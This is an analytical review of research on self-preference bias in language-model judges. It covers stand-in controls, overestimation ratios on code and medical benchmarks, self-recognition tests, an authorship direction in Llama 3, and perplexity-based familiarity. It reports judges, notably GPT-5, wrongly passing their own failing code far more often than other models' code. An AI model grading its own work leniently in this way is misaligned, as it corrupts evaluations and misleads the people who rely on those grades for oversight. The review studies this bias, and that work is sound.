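GPT-4's result of −22.8 on XSUM can't establish that it disfavours its own summaries, because the stand-ins may have been better than the summaries they replaced. They came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all released well after GPT-4. A stand-in has to lose to the same opponent as the judge's answer, but it can lose by less. If the opponent's summary deserves a 7, the judge's own a 4 and the stand-in a 6, the last two both count as losers, but an unbiased judge would still vote for the stand-in more often than for its own summary. Another reason for caution is that the reference verdicts on these summaries also came from a model, GPT-5.

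The same problem can work in the other direction. A strong judge fails few questions, and many of the models that fail with it are weaker and may write worse answers. The judge's wrong answer could then get more votes because it is better written. Roytburg and colleagues argue that their matching largely avoids this, since the judges' win rates and those of their stand-ins correlate at 0.85. In a stricter check, they drew stand-ins only from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Averaged over mathematics, code and factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, Qwen2.5-32B's from 11.6 to 3.9, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 4.4 to 2.1. The reduced figures for Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B are within one standard error of zero.

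In another check, Roytburg and colleagues kept only stand-ins that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, because a judge that still believes its wrong answer may vote for it no matter who wrote it. Here Qwen2.5-72B's excess was again 7.9 points, Qwen2.5-32B's was 11.8 and Llama-3.3-70B's was 13.5. They conclude that their results hold under all three ways of choosing stand-ins. The broad pattern does hold, but the effect changes sign for four of the eleven judges depending on the method, and its size in the strongest judges also varies a good deal.

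Shared style is a more serious limit on the control. Chat models often write alike, with similar layouts and turns of phrase, and a judge may like that style no matter who wrote the answer. Suppose the judge in the 200-pair example votes for its own losing answers 50% of the time, for other chatbots' losing answers 45% of the time, and for people's losing answers 30% of the time. The control gives an excess of 5 points with chatbots as stand-ins, but would give 20 with people. The 15-point difference would be the effect of a style that the judge shares with other chatbots, and the usual control removes it along with the effect of difficulty.

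The relevant figure depends on how the judge is used. If it compares two chatbots that write alike, the relevant advantage is 5 points. If a company uses it to compare its chatbot with human staff, the staff are at a disadvantage of the full 20 points. Roytburg and colleagues found that leaving out stand-ins from the judge's own family hardly changed their results, which suggests that closely related models aren't the main problem. That check doesn't address a style shared by models from different developers.

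They offer a further argument from the entropy of the votes, a measure of how evenly the judge divides its probability between two answers. For a probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy equals 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the judge becomes certain. On the questions a judge had lost, its average entropy when judging itself correlated at 0.85 with its average entropy when judging stand-ins. Roytburg and colleagues take this as a sign that uncertainty, rather than narcissism, explains much of the reported bias. However, entropy is the same for p = 0.9 and p = 0.1. A judge that strongly favoured its own wrong answers and strongly opposed everyone else's would have equal entropy in both cases, so the correlation is weak evidence against bias.

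### Yes/no criteria and the problem with ratios

Pombal and colleagues study the same question with yes/no criteria instead of pairs. Their twelve judges, which also wrote the answers, come from the Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3, GPT and Claude 4.5 lines. A program can determine the correct verdict on two of their benchmarks. One is IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The other is LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The researchers turned 5,685 hidden tests for 177 problems into criteria, so the judge has to decide whether a program would pass each test.

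They first calculate an overestimation rate, the share of failed criteria that the judge wrongly marks as met. Their measure of self-preference compares two such rates:

ratio = overestimation rate for the judge's own answers / average overestimation rate for unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient with itself and with unrelated models. The denominator excludes models from the judge's own family and serves much the same purpose as the stand-in rate in the pairwise control. Unlike in that control, the unrelated models may have failed different criteria from the judge, and these may be easier or harder to check.

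Eight of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1 on LiveCodeBench, and GPT-5 had by far the highest, at 20.15. But the ratio doesn't show how common the errors are. A judge that wrongly passes 2% of its own failures and 0.1% of other models' failures would also have a ratio of 20, with a gap of only 1.9 percentage points. The next table compares that hypothetical judge with five real ones.

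| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Own failures marked as passes | Unrelated models' failures marked as passes | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 2.0% | 0.1% | 1.9 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 36.1 | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 16.6 | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 13.0 | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 19.9 | 1.34 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | −1.3 | 0.83 |

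GPT-5's gap is large by either measure. Llama 4 Maverick has a larger gap than GPT-oss-120B but a much lower ratio. It marks most failed tests as passed, whoever wrote the program, which limits how high its ratio can be.

The same ceiling affects the IFEval results. All but one of the ratios are above 1, but only those of Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30) are significantly so. Gemma 3 4B marked 95.8% of unrelated models' failures as passes, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had marked all of its own failures as passes. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53, because GPT-5 failed only 32 criteria, seven of which it wrongly marked as passes.

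### Whether difficulty explains GPT-5's ratio

A strong programmer's bugs tend to be subtle, so GPT-5 might miss its own bugs because they are hard for anyone to see. Pombal and colleagues found some support for this. They measured how hard each program was to judge by the twelve judges' average accuracy on it. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests came from programs on which average accuracy was below 70%, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B.

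They then recalculated the ratios within bands of difficulty. If difficulty fully explained the ratios, they should fall to about 1. GPT-5's ratio was lower than 20 but still far above 1 in the three harder bands, at 13.7 where average accuracy was 50–60%, 14.7 at 60–70% and 7.4 at 70–80%. It was zero in the easiest of the four main bands, 80–90%, because GPT-5 passed none of its own failures there.

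GPT-oss-120B's results are less consistent. Its ratio was 1.13 in the hardest of the four main bands and 7.35 in the easiest. The ratio near 1 suggests that difficulty accounts for much of its apparent bias. But a fuller breakdown includes a few even harder programs, and on those its ratio was 8.36 in the 40–50% band and 2.66 in the 20–30% band, which contains only two programs. There are too few cases to tell how its self-preference varies with difficulty.

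These bands measure how hard a program is for judges in general, but Roytburg and colleagues are concerned with questions that are hard for a particular judge. Comparing only tests that two models both fail comes closer to their control. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both failed 209 of the tests, and on these GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failing code as Claude's. The same comparison gave ratios of 7.1 with GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 with Qwen 3 235B. GPT-5 could still recognise that the other models' code was wrong on tests it had failed itself, which is hard to reconcile with general poor judgement.

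GPT-5 may wrongly pass its own code because it misreads the problem the same way when writing and when checking, rather than because the code is its own. A single misreading can make a program fail many tests, so the 128 tests that GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed may come from a small number of programs. If they do, the true uncertainty is larger than the published confidence intervals, which Pombal and colleagues calculated as if the tests were independent.

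### Medical criteria without an answer key

On HealthBench, a medical chat benchmark, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large judges, one from each family, as the reference verdict. They calculated a judge's shift for a model by subtracting the reference score from the judge's score, then subtracting that judge's average difference across all models. For example, a judge that scores models 6 points above the reference on average and itself 10 points above has a shift of +4 for itself.

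GPT-5's shift in its own favour was 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B's was 10.9. But Gemma 3 4B is a fairly inaccurate judge, and some of its error seems to have little to do with authorship. Four judges from other families, the two Llama models and the two smaller Qwen models, also overrated its answers by 3 to 5 points, which leaves roughly 6 to 8 points of its shift that shared error doesn't explain. The same four judges had negative shifts for GPT-5's answers, so shared error doesn't explain GPT-5's result.

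The Llama judges had ratios below 1 on this benchmark (0.80 for Scout and 0.71 for Maverick), meaning they were stricter with their own failures than with other models'. Some other ratios depend on which models supply the reference, because including models from the judge's own family in the panel concealed part of the bias. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was 1.00 with the original panel, which included the model itself, and 1.26 with a panel that had no models from its family. GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67 after the same change.

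To find out which criteria were most affected, Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to about 212,000 verdicts. Self-preference was stronger in conversations about emergency referrals and global health, where the odds of overestimation rose about twice as much for the judge's own answers as for others'. The estimate for conversations about communication was 6.5 times, but with an interval from about 1.1 to 38. Self-preference did not detectably depend on what a criterion checked, such as communication quality, accuracy or instruction-following.

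### Outside judges on the same answers

Another way to control for difficulty is to compare how different judges rate the same answer. Ansari and colleagues did this with medical answers and found that models ranked their own 1.22 places higher on average than outside judges did.

Poor judgement could produce part of that result. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. If outside judges put that answer near the bottom, random ranking would look like self-preference. This may have happened with the two Qwen models. Outside judges ranked Qwen 3.5 122B's answers at about 6.6, and the model ranked them at about 5.9, closer to the middle.

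Random errors can't explain the other six judges' rankings, because all six placed their own answers above the middle and higher than the outside judges did. The outside judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers near the top, so careless ranking would have pushed them down. Differing standards could still explain the rankings.

Ansari and colleagues removed the five criteria from the prompt for 100 questions to test whether they caused the gap. The average gap hardly changed, at 1.26 places, and seven of the eight judges still favoured themselves. Across medical specialties, the gap ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, but differences of that size could easily have arisen by chance. In simulated consultations the gap was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear trend as the conversations grew longer.

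*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tests for self-preference using both human preferences and outside judges. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages: English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. Annotators chose the better answer, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve model judges then did the same. The researchers tested whether judges favoured answers from their own model or family more than the annotators and a set of control judges did.

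Control judges are useful because models share tastes and errors that people don't have. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with the annotators (0.46 versus 0.28 on an index where chance agreement is 0). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotators gave a different one. A comparison with people alone would count some of these shared errors as self-preference.

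Nine of the twelve combinations of judge and related author showed self-preference, by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The largest was GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's answers. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama-3.3-70B disfavoured its own by 3.2. Knowing that a judge is related to the author is therefore not enough to predict its preference, even among one developer's models.

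Mikhailov and colleagues found the largest average effects for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3), and the smallest for safety (1.7). They link this pattern to how subjective each quality is and cite Pombal and colleagues as finding the same. The HealthBench regression only partly supports this, since it showed differences between conversation topics but not between subjective and verifiable criteria. The small safety effect may also have a simpler cause, since annotators called 94.6% of the pairs a tie on safety, which usually left little difference for a judge to exaggerate.

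This benchmark's human labelling is fairly limited. One annotator labelled each pair and another person reviewed the label, so there is no measure of how often two annotators would have agreed. Each non-English language has 86 to 200 pairs, based on at most 20 requests. That is enough to show that the effect occurs in more than one language, but not to rank languages by its strength.

A 2026 experiment on revision found no self-preference. A model wrote a draft for an IFEval prompt, and the benchmark's program confirmed that the draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it. The model then accepted or rejected the edit, either as the draft's author in the same conversation or as a fresh model reading it neutrally. In 85 comparisons across four model families, authors rejected these good edits 5.1 points less often than fresh models did (95% interval, 12.9 points less often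 to 2.7 points more often).

The sample was too small to exclude effects below about 13 points. The average excess across all 54 combinations in Roytburg and colleagues' results is about 3 points, which an experiment of this size would probably miss. Accepting a correction also differs from choosing between two complete answers, because no rival author can win. When authors rejected a good edit, 97% of the reasons they gave were about supposed flaws in the edit rather than a preference for the original.

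### Where the results conflict

GPT-5's large gap on code is compatible with the low average in Roytburg and colleagues' study. Most of their judges are open models from 2024, many of them small, and the excess tended to grow with model size. Their average is therefore a poor guide to how a much stronger model will behave.

Some results appear to conflict because they measure different things in the same data. On HealthBench, Llama 4 Scout has a ratio of 0.80, which suggests that it is hard on itself, and a score shift of +2.6 points, which suggests the reverse. The ratio counts only failed criteria that the judge wrongly passes. The shift covers every criterion, including those an answer meets but the judge wrongly fails, and gives more weight to criteria that count more toward the final score. A judge can be strict about the criteria its own answers fail and still favor itself overall if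 it seldom fails criteria they meet.

How much a model favours itself also depends on the task. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers to everyday requests much less often than their baseline predicted. Pombal and colleagues found that the same model was 1.78 times as likely to pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. Llama-3.3-70B had an excess of 23 points on factual questions and slightly less than zero in mathematics. A single figure for either model would therefore be misleading.

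The evidence on whether judges favour models from their own family is harder to reconcile. If they did, related models would make poor stand-ins, and removing them should raise the measured excess, but Roytburg and colleagues found almost no change. Yet GPT-5 was about twelve times as likely to pass failed code from GPT-oss-120B as from unrelated models, and the two Claude judges were 1.6 to 1.7 times as likely to pass each other's. For most of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges, the corresponding ratio was between 0.9 and 1.3. Most of Roytburg and colleagues' judges came from these three families. The only OpenAI judges in their results were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which judged news summaries and had no related models among the stand-ins.

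## Recognising one's own text, and whether recognition causes favouring

Panickssery and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models favour their own text because they recognise it, which could explain the bias that remains after the stand-in control. If they are right, hiding the author's name from the judge will not prevent the bias, because the judge can recognise its own writing from the text alone.

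For recognition to cause favouring, a judge has to tell the two texts apart, identify one as its own, and rate it higher for that reason. Each of these steps can happen without the next. Suppose a teacher marks a pile of unsigned essays that includes one she wrote years ago. She might notice that it differs from the others without realising that it is hers, or realise it and still mark it fairly. She might also give it a high mark without recognising it, because she still likes the way she wrote then. Panickssery and colleagues' definition of self-preference allows for this last case, since it doesn't assume that the model recognises its own text.

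### The 2024 recognition tests

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2 chat model summarised the same articles. In the paired test, a model received an article with two summaries, one of them its own, and had to identify which one it had written. In the single test, it received one summary and answered yes or no to whether it had written it.

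GPT-4 identified its own summary in 73.5% of pairs. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did only slightly better than chance overall. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, and Llama 2 could not do so effectively with any others. GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its own summaries from GPT-4's.

A model's ability to tell its own summaries from human ones is weak evidence that it recognises its own writing. The human summaries in CNN/DailyMail read like headlines ("Young actor says he has no plans to fritter his cash away"), so a model could pick out its own just because it reads like a chatbot's. Comparisons between chatbots are more informative. The researchers expected GPT-4 to distinguish its own summaries from Llama 2's more easily than from GPT-3.5's, because Llama 2 is less similar to GPT-4, but it did not.

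Accuracy fell for every model in the single test. Only GPT-4 still distinguished authors reasonably well, yet it almost never said it had written a summary, even when it had. Both results are possible because the researchers scored the test by comparing the probabilities of "yes" for different summaries. If GPT-4 gives "yes" a probability of 3% for its own summary and 1% for another model's, its own summary's share of the total is 0.75, which counts as good recognition even though GPT-4 denied writing either one. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 instead claimed too many summaries as their own.

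The results also depended on the kind of text. Panickssery and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues that used pairs of ten-sentence fables. In that experiment GPT-3.5 was more accurate than GPT-4, which was right less than half the time.

### Newer models and negative results

Later studies disagree about whether models can recognise their own text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two of them. Laine and colleagues asked models to pick out their own continuation of a passage and got mixed results, with some models clearly above chance. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) notes that different prompts could bring out this ability. Davidson and colleagues asked models to identify their own answer and found no consistent self-recognition. The models chose the answer they seemed to consider best, whoever had written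 it.

The largest negative result comes from *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, prompted for stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then read all the texts, one at a time. In one task it said whether it had written the text, and in another it chose the author from a list of the ten models.

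A model that always answers "no" in the yes/no task is right 90% of the time, because it wrote only a tenth of the texts. The ten models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and none scored above 90%. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never answered "yes", while GLM-4.5 did so for nearly half of the texts. The lowest score on the long texts was 11.4%, close to the 10% that a model would get by always answering "yes".

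Bai and colleagues call this a consistent failure of self-recognition. The models did fail to recognise their own texts reliably, but a model that scores below 90% may still be able, to some degree, to tell its own texts from others'. Suppose a model labels 55% of its own texts and 25% of all other texts as its own. Its accuracy is 73%, well below the 90% it would get by always answering "no". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its "yes" answers that are correct with the share of its own texts that it identifies, is 0.29, which is consistent with the study, where every F1 score was below 0.30. If the same model had to choose between one of its own texts and another, and picked at random whenever it would have labelled both or neither as its own, it would be right 65% of the time. Modest success in pairs, as in the 2024 tests, could therefore coexist with these results. Bai and colleagues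 used only single texts, so we can't tell from their study whether it does.

The models did worse at choosing an author from the list. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, where chance is 10%, and only four or five of the ten ever chose themselves. Most answers seem to have depended on the names' reputations. GPT and Claude models wrote 40% of the texts but received 94% of the attributions for short texts and 97.7% for long ones. Some models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and they often associated good writing with these families. GPT-5 sometimes treated "gpt-5" as an invented name, presumably because its training data predated its release.

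In one case GPT-5 noticed the phrase "not merely X but Y" and attributed the text to Claude. Gemini had written it, and used "not merely" more often than any other model in the study. Misattributing a style like this could stop a model from identifying its own text even if it could tell that text apart from the rest.

A model may also decline to claim a text for reasons other than an inability to recognise it. In one answer, GPT-5 reasoned that it was better to say "no" than to claim authorship without certainty, and Bai and colleagues suggest that developers may train commercial models to avoid such claims. Adding the list of possible authors to the yes/no question made little difference.

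### An authorship signal inside Llama 3

A model's answers are indirect evidence of what it can distinguish, so some researchers have looked at its internal activity. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, studied a small chat model from Meta. (This is Nina Panickssery, not the Arjun Panickssery of the summary experiments.) They compared it with its base model, an earlier stage that had learned to continue text but had not yet been trained as a chat assistant.

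The researchers began with pairs of summaries or continuations from four datasets. The chat model could tell its own texts from human ones in all four datasets and from other models' texts in three. Much of this ability depended on length, since its texts were usually longer. When they cut all texts to the same length, the chat model lost most or all of its ability to tell its own texts from those of other chat models. It could still tell its own texts from human ones, though usually less well.

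The base model also used length as a cue, but in the wrong direction. It tended to attribute the longer text to someone else, although its own texts were longer. It could therefore tell the texts apart but not correctly identify its own. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model learned what its own writing is like during later training, when it was exposed to its own outputs.

When the two models saw one text at a time, the chat model gave its own text a higher probability of authorship than the human text in 57% of cases on CNN, 61% on XSUM and 66% on a set of continuations. On the fourth dataset it did so in 52% of cases, which was indistinguishable from chance. The base model did so in 48% to 51% of cases on all four datasets. These results are for a small model, and the researchers found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better in the same kind of test.

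The chat model also made little use of perplexity, although its own texts usually had lower perplexity than human ones. In the continuation dataset this was true of 99% of pairs, so choosing the text with lower perplexity would have given nearly perfect accuracy. The model's answers correlated only weakly and inconsistently with perplexity, never above 0.16.

Ackerman and Panickssery looked for the internal signal using texts whose authorship the chat model had judged correctly. As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The researchers averaged these numbers separately over the model's own texts and the human texts, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the model's internal activity, which they could add, subtract or remove while the model ran.

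Adding the direction in the middle layers made the model claim it had written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. In one example, the model attributed a news report about election lawsuits to a journalist, but with the direction added it answered, "I think that I wrote this!" Removing the direction altogether reduced the share of texts it claimed from about half to under 30%, regardless of who wrote them, and did not change its answers to unrelated two-choice questions. The model therefore seems to use this direction when it claims authorship.

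It is less clear that the signal is specific to the model's own writing. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technical. It looks more like a signal for how chat assistants write, which would explain why the model could hardly tell its own texts from other assistants' once their lengths were equal. Removing the signal from the texts also had a much smaller effect than adding it. For single texts, removing it lowered the probability of the correct answer in 56% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect.

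All of these experiments were about authorship claims. They show that a model can have an internal signal that controls whether it claims to have written a text, but they don't show that this signal affects how the model judges quality.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests a different mechanism for recognition. It reports that models can distinguish text they intended to write from text they did not, apparently by comparing the text with their earlier internal activity. This could help a model that reviews its draft within the same conversation, but a judge usually receives the finished text in a new prompt, so it may have no earlier activity to compare the text with.

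### From recognition to favouring

Panickssery and colleagues tried to connect recognition to preference by training models to recognise their own summaries. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training changes how well a model recognises its own summaries.
2. Its self-preference changes along with its recognition, roughly in a straight line.
3. The quality of the summaries doesn't explain this.
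4. Training on unrelated tasks doesn't explain it either.

They conclude that models probably prefer their own summaries because they recognise them. They call their evidence initial and say that the correlation between recognition and preference does not prove a cause on its own.

Training clearly improves recognition. The researchers used 500 articles from one dataset for training and the other 500 for testing. Each training example paired the model's own summary with one by another model or a person, and the correct response was the number of the model's own summary. After training, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were both more than 90% accurate, and the skill carried over to the other dataset. However, a model could learn this task the same way it would learn to spot summaries by any other author. High accuracy after training shows that the summaries contain enough clues to identify their author,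 but it is weak evidence of what an untrained judge does with those clues.

A straight line is what we would expect if recognition caused favouring. Suppose two summaries are equally good, the judge correctly identifies its own with probability r, and it votes for whichever summary it identifies as its own with probability b. Then

self-preference = r × b + (1 − r) × (1 − b) = 0.5 + 2 × (r − 0.5) × (b − 0.5)

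If training changes the recognition rate r but not b, the rate at which the model votes for the summary it takes to be its own, self-preference changes linearly with r and equals 0.5 when r is 0.5. The formula also limits how much self-preference recognition can explain. GPT-4's recognition rate is 0.735, so its self-preference cannot exceed 0.735 even if it always votes for the summary it takes to be its own. If it votes for that summary 70% of the time, self-preference is only 0.59, because when it misidentifies the author it usually votes for its rival's summary.

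But a change in confidence could produce a similar line. Both scores are averages of probabilities, and Panickssery and colleagues describe them as measures of a model's confidence. Suppose a model gives its own summary the higher probability in 70 of 100 pairs, both when asked which summary it wrote and when asked which is better. If the higher probability is always 0.60, both scores are 0.54. If training raises it to 0.95, both scores rise to 0.68. The model now appears to recognise and prefer its own summaries more, although it still favours the same summary in every pair. The researchers did find that training made models more confident. Confidence can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also became much more accurate at recognition, but it could account for part of the line.

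If favouring depends on recognising a particular summary, a model's recognition and preference answers should also correlate across individual pairs of summaries. Panickssery and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, a correlation based only on the order of the values. The table shows τ before and after training on 500 articles from the same dataset.

| Model and dataset | Before training | After training |
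|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2, CNN/DailyMail | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The correlation is positive throughout, and the researchers say it does not change meaningfully as recognition improves. That fairly describes the overall pattern, but not GPT-3.5 on XSUM, where the correlation rose considerably. Llama 2's correlation of 0.73 before training is the hardest figure to reconcile with the causal argument. At that stage Llama 2 could hardly tell its own summaries from other models', so its answers about authorship could not have reflected much recognition, yet they agreed closely with its answers about quality. The simplest explanation is that it answered both questions on the same basis, perhaps by choosing the summary it judged better, as Davidson and colleagues observed in other models.

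This raises the possibility that preference drives the recognition score. Panickssery and colleagues considered one version of this, that a model identifies its own summaries because they are better. They had judges compare summaries by the models trained on recognition with summaries by the original models. The judges slightly disfavoured the new summaries (0.46 on average, after leaving out training runs that had ruined the model's writing), so the training had not made the models better writers. But this check doesn't rule out that a judge claims the summary it likes, even when it is wrong about which one is better.

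They also point out that when two models judge the same pairs, their self-preference scores total more than 1. If one model gives its own summaries 0.65 and the other gives its own 0.50, the total is 1.15, so both must favour themselves on some pairs. This is evidence of a real disagreement, since the total would average 1 if the judges voted at random. But the same disagreement would arise if each model liked its own style without recognising it.

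### What the control tasks rule out

Training might have raised self-preference for some reason unrelated to recognition. To test this, Panickssery and colleagues trained the same models on five other tasks: choosing the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, always answering "1", and answering at random. The resulting models showed the same linear relationship between recognition and self-preference scores as those trained on recognition. They take this as evidence against a confounder, another factor that affects both scores.

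The result does rule out the possibility that any training makes a model favour itself, whether or not its recognition changes. If that were so, the control models would have had high self-preference and low recognition, placing them above the line, but they were not there. The result does not rule out that training changes something that affects both scores, such as confidence, because the control models would then fall on the line too.

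Two of the controls would fall on the line whether or not recognition causes favouring. A model that always answers "1" chooses its own summary in one order and the other summary in the reverse order, so it averages 0.5 on both recognition and preference. A model that answers at random also scores about 0.5 on both.

The role of length is harder to interpret. Panickssery and colleagues argue that if a model recognises its own text by its wordiness, wordiness is part of recognition and not a rival explanation. That seems right for a model that uses length to identify its own summary and then favours it for being its own. But a judge that prefers long summaries, and also picks the longer one when asked which is its own, would get the same recognition and preference scores without recognition affecting its preference. The control cannot distinguish these judges. Llama 3 relies on length, so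 this is a practical problem, at least for small models.

The control tasks also do not rule out that the model may have carried over a habit from one question to the other. The prompts about authorship and quality began with the same instruction and required the same kind of answer, "1" or "2". After many examples in which the correct response was the number of its own summary, a model might keep giving that number when asked which summary was better. This could be tested by training GPT-3.5 to pick out Llama 2's summaries and then asking it which summaries are better. If it started to prefer Llama 2's, the training would have created a preference for whichever author the model had learned to pick, without self-recognition playing a role.

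Panickssery and colleagues accept that their experiments do not show that recognising an individual summary causes a model to prefer it. They suggest rewording a model's text until the model no longer recognises it, then checking whether the preference disappears. But rewording also makes the text less familiar to the model, so this test would need a way to separate the effect of recognition from that of familiarity.

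### Judges that claim the outputs they favour

GPT-4's preference for its own summaries, the starting point of the 2024 argument, is also poor evidence of a bias that recognition has to explain. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own losing summaries less often than they chose the stand-ins. Roytburg and colleagues did not retest the linear relationship between recognition and self-preference found in the training experiments, which is a separate result.

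Pombal and colleagues provide more recent evidence for recognition as an explanation of self-preference. They asked nine open models whether they had written each output, then split each judge's own outputs into those it claimed and those it did not. They calculated a self-preference ratio for each group, where 1 means a judge is no more lenient with itself than with unrelated models.

| Benchmark | Ratio for outputs the judge claimed | Ratio for outputs it did not claim |
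|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench (medical chat) | 1.01 | 0.78 |

On code, judges were nearly twice as likely to pass their own failing programs as other models' when they claimed the program as their own, and less likely when they did not. Pombal and colleagues regard this as support for the 2024 account. On IFEval the confidence intervals overlap, so there may be no difference between claimed and unclaimed outputs. On HealthBench judges were more lenient with the outputs they claimed than with the ones they did not, but no more lenient with claimed outputs than with other models'.

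If recognition alone caused favouring, a judge would treat its own unclaimed outputs like anyone else's, and the ratio for those outputs would be about 1. On code and medical chat it was well below 1. One explanation is that judges claim outputs that look good to them and deny writing those that look bad. A judge would then both claim and pass a faulty program that looks correct, and do neither for one that looks wrong. This would produce the pattern on code even if claiming a program had no effect on the verdict.

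Differences between judges could also contribute. The table combines nine models whose overall ratios on code differed widely. If the judges with high ratios also claimed most of what they read, they would raise the figure for claimed outputs even if no judge treated its claimed and unclaimed programs differently. A breakdown by judge would show whether this happened. It would also help to know how lenient judges are with other models' programs that they claim by mistake, because they should favour those too if claiming a program is what causes the favouring.

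GPT-5, which had by far the largest ratio on code, was not among the nine judges. It wrongly passed 38% of its own failures but only 1.9% of unrelated models'. For recognition alone to explain that gap, GPT-5 would have to identify at least 37% of its own failing code, even if it passed everything it identified, and it would have to rarely mistake other models' code for its own. In Bai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 almost never identified its own writing as its own. Those tests used essays and stories, and code may be easier to recognise, but their results give no evidence of recognition that precise.

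Bai and colleagues conclude that recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference, and suggest that judges respond to familiar features of style. They argue partly that a model must be able to recognise its own output before it can prefer it, but a judge can prefer its own text for features it would like in anyone's. Their evidence also can't exclude the possibility that a judge responds to its own text without being able or willing to say that it wrote it. Llama 3's internal signal was stronger for the model's own texts than for human ones even in the base model, which could not identify its own texts. If a signal like this can affect a verdict directly, asking a judge whether it wrote a text is a poor way to find out whether authorship influenced the score.

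## Familiar wording and shared style

Under Wataoka and colleagues' familiarity explanation, a judge gives higher marks to wording it finds predictable, even if it doesn't recognise the text as its own. The judge should therefore also favour text by other models that write in a similar way, so it helps to look at cases where judges favour text they did not write.

### How perplexity measures familiarity

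Perplexity combines the probabilities that a model gives to a text's successive tokens into one number:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens, the sum runs over all of them, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of one text the probabilities 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625. Their product is 1/16, the fourth root of that is 1/2, and the perplexity is 2. If it gives the four tokens of a second text 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. Roughly, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens in the first text and among four in the second.

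Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, explain why a model's own text tends to have low perplexity. A model writes by producing tokens to which it assigns high probability, and it assigns them high probability again when it reads the text back. Suppose a judge begins 80% of its answers with "Sure" and 20% with "Certainly", while another model does the reverse. Over many answers, the judge's perplexity on that opening word is about 1.6 for its own answers and 3.8 for the other model's. But it would be only 1.25 for a third model that always begins with "Sure". A judge's own text is therefore usually familiar to it, but text by a more formulaic author can be even more predictable.

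### The test on Chatbot Arena

Wataoka and colleagues tested their explanation on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. They sorted the pairs into bins by the difference in the judge's perplexity on the two answers, then compared how often the judge and the human raters chose a given answer in each bin. They needed the human rates for comparison because people may also prefer predictable answers, perhaps because these are clearer. Four of the six judges tested (Vicuna-13b, Vicuna-7b, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b, all early open models) depended on perplexity more than people did.

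Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. For the same four judges, the judge's own answers and other models' answers won about equally often when the difference in perplexity was the same. The exceptions were dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b. The researchers conclude that the bias is essentially a preference for low perplexity, and that authorship matters only because a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

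The researchers could not test GPT-4, which had the largest bias of their eight judges, or GPT-3.5-Turbo, because they could not obtain perplexities for either. To cover stronger judges, they added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also depended on perplexity more than people did. However, the dataset had no human ratings of these models' answers, so the researchers could not compare how the models treated their own answers with how they treated others'.

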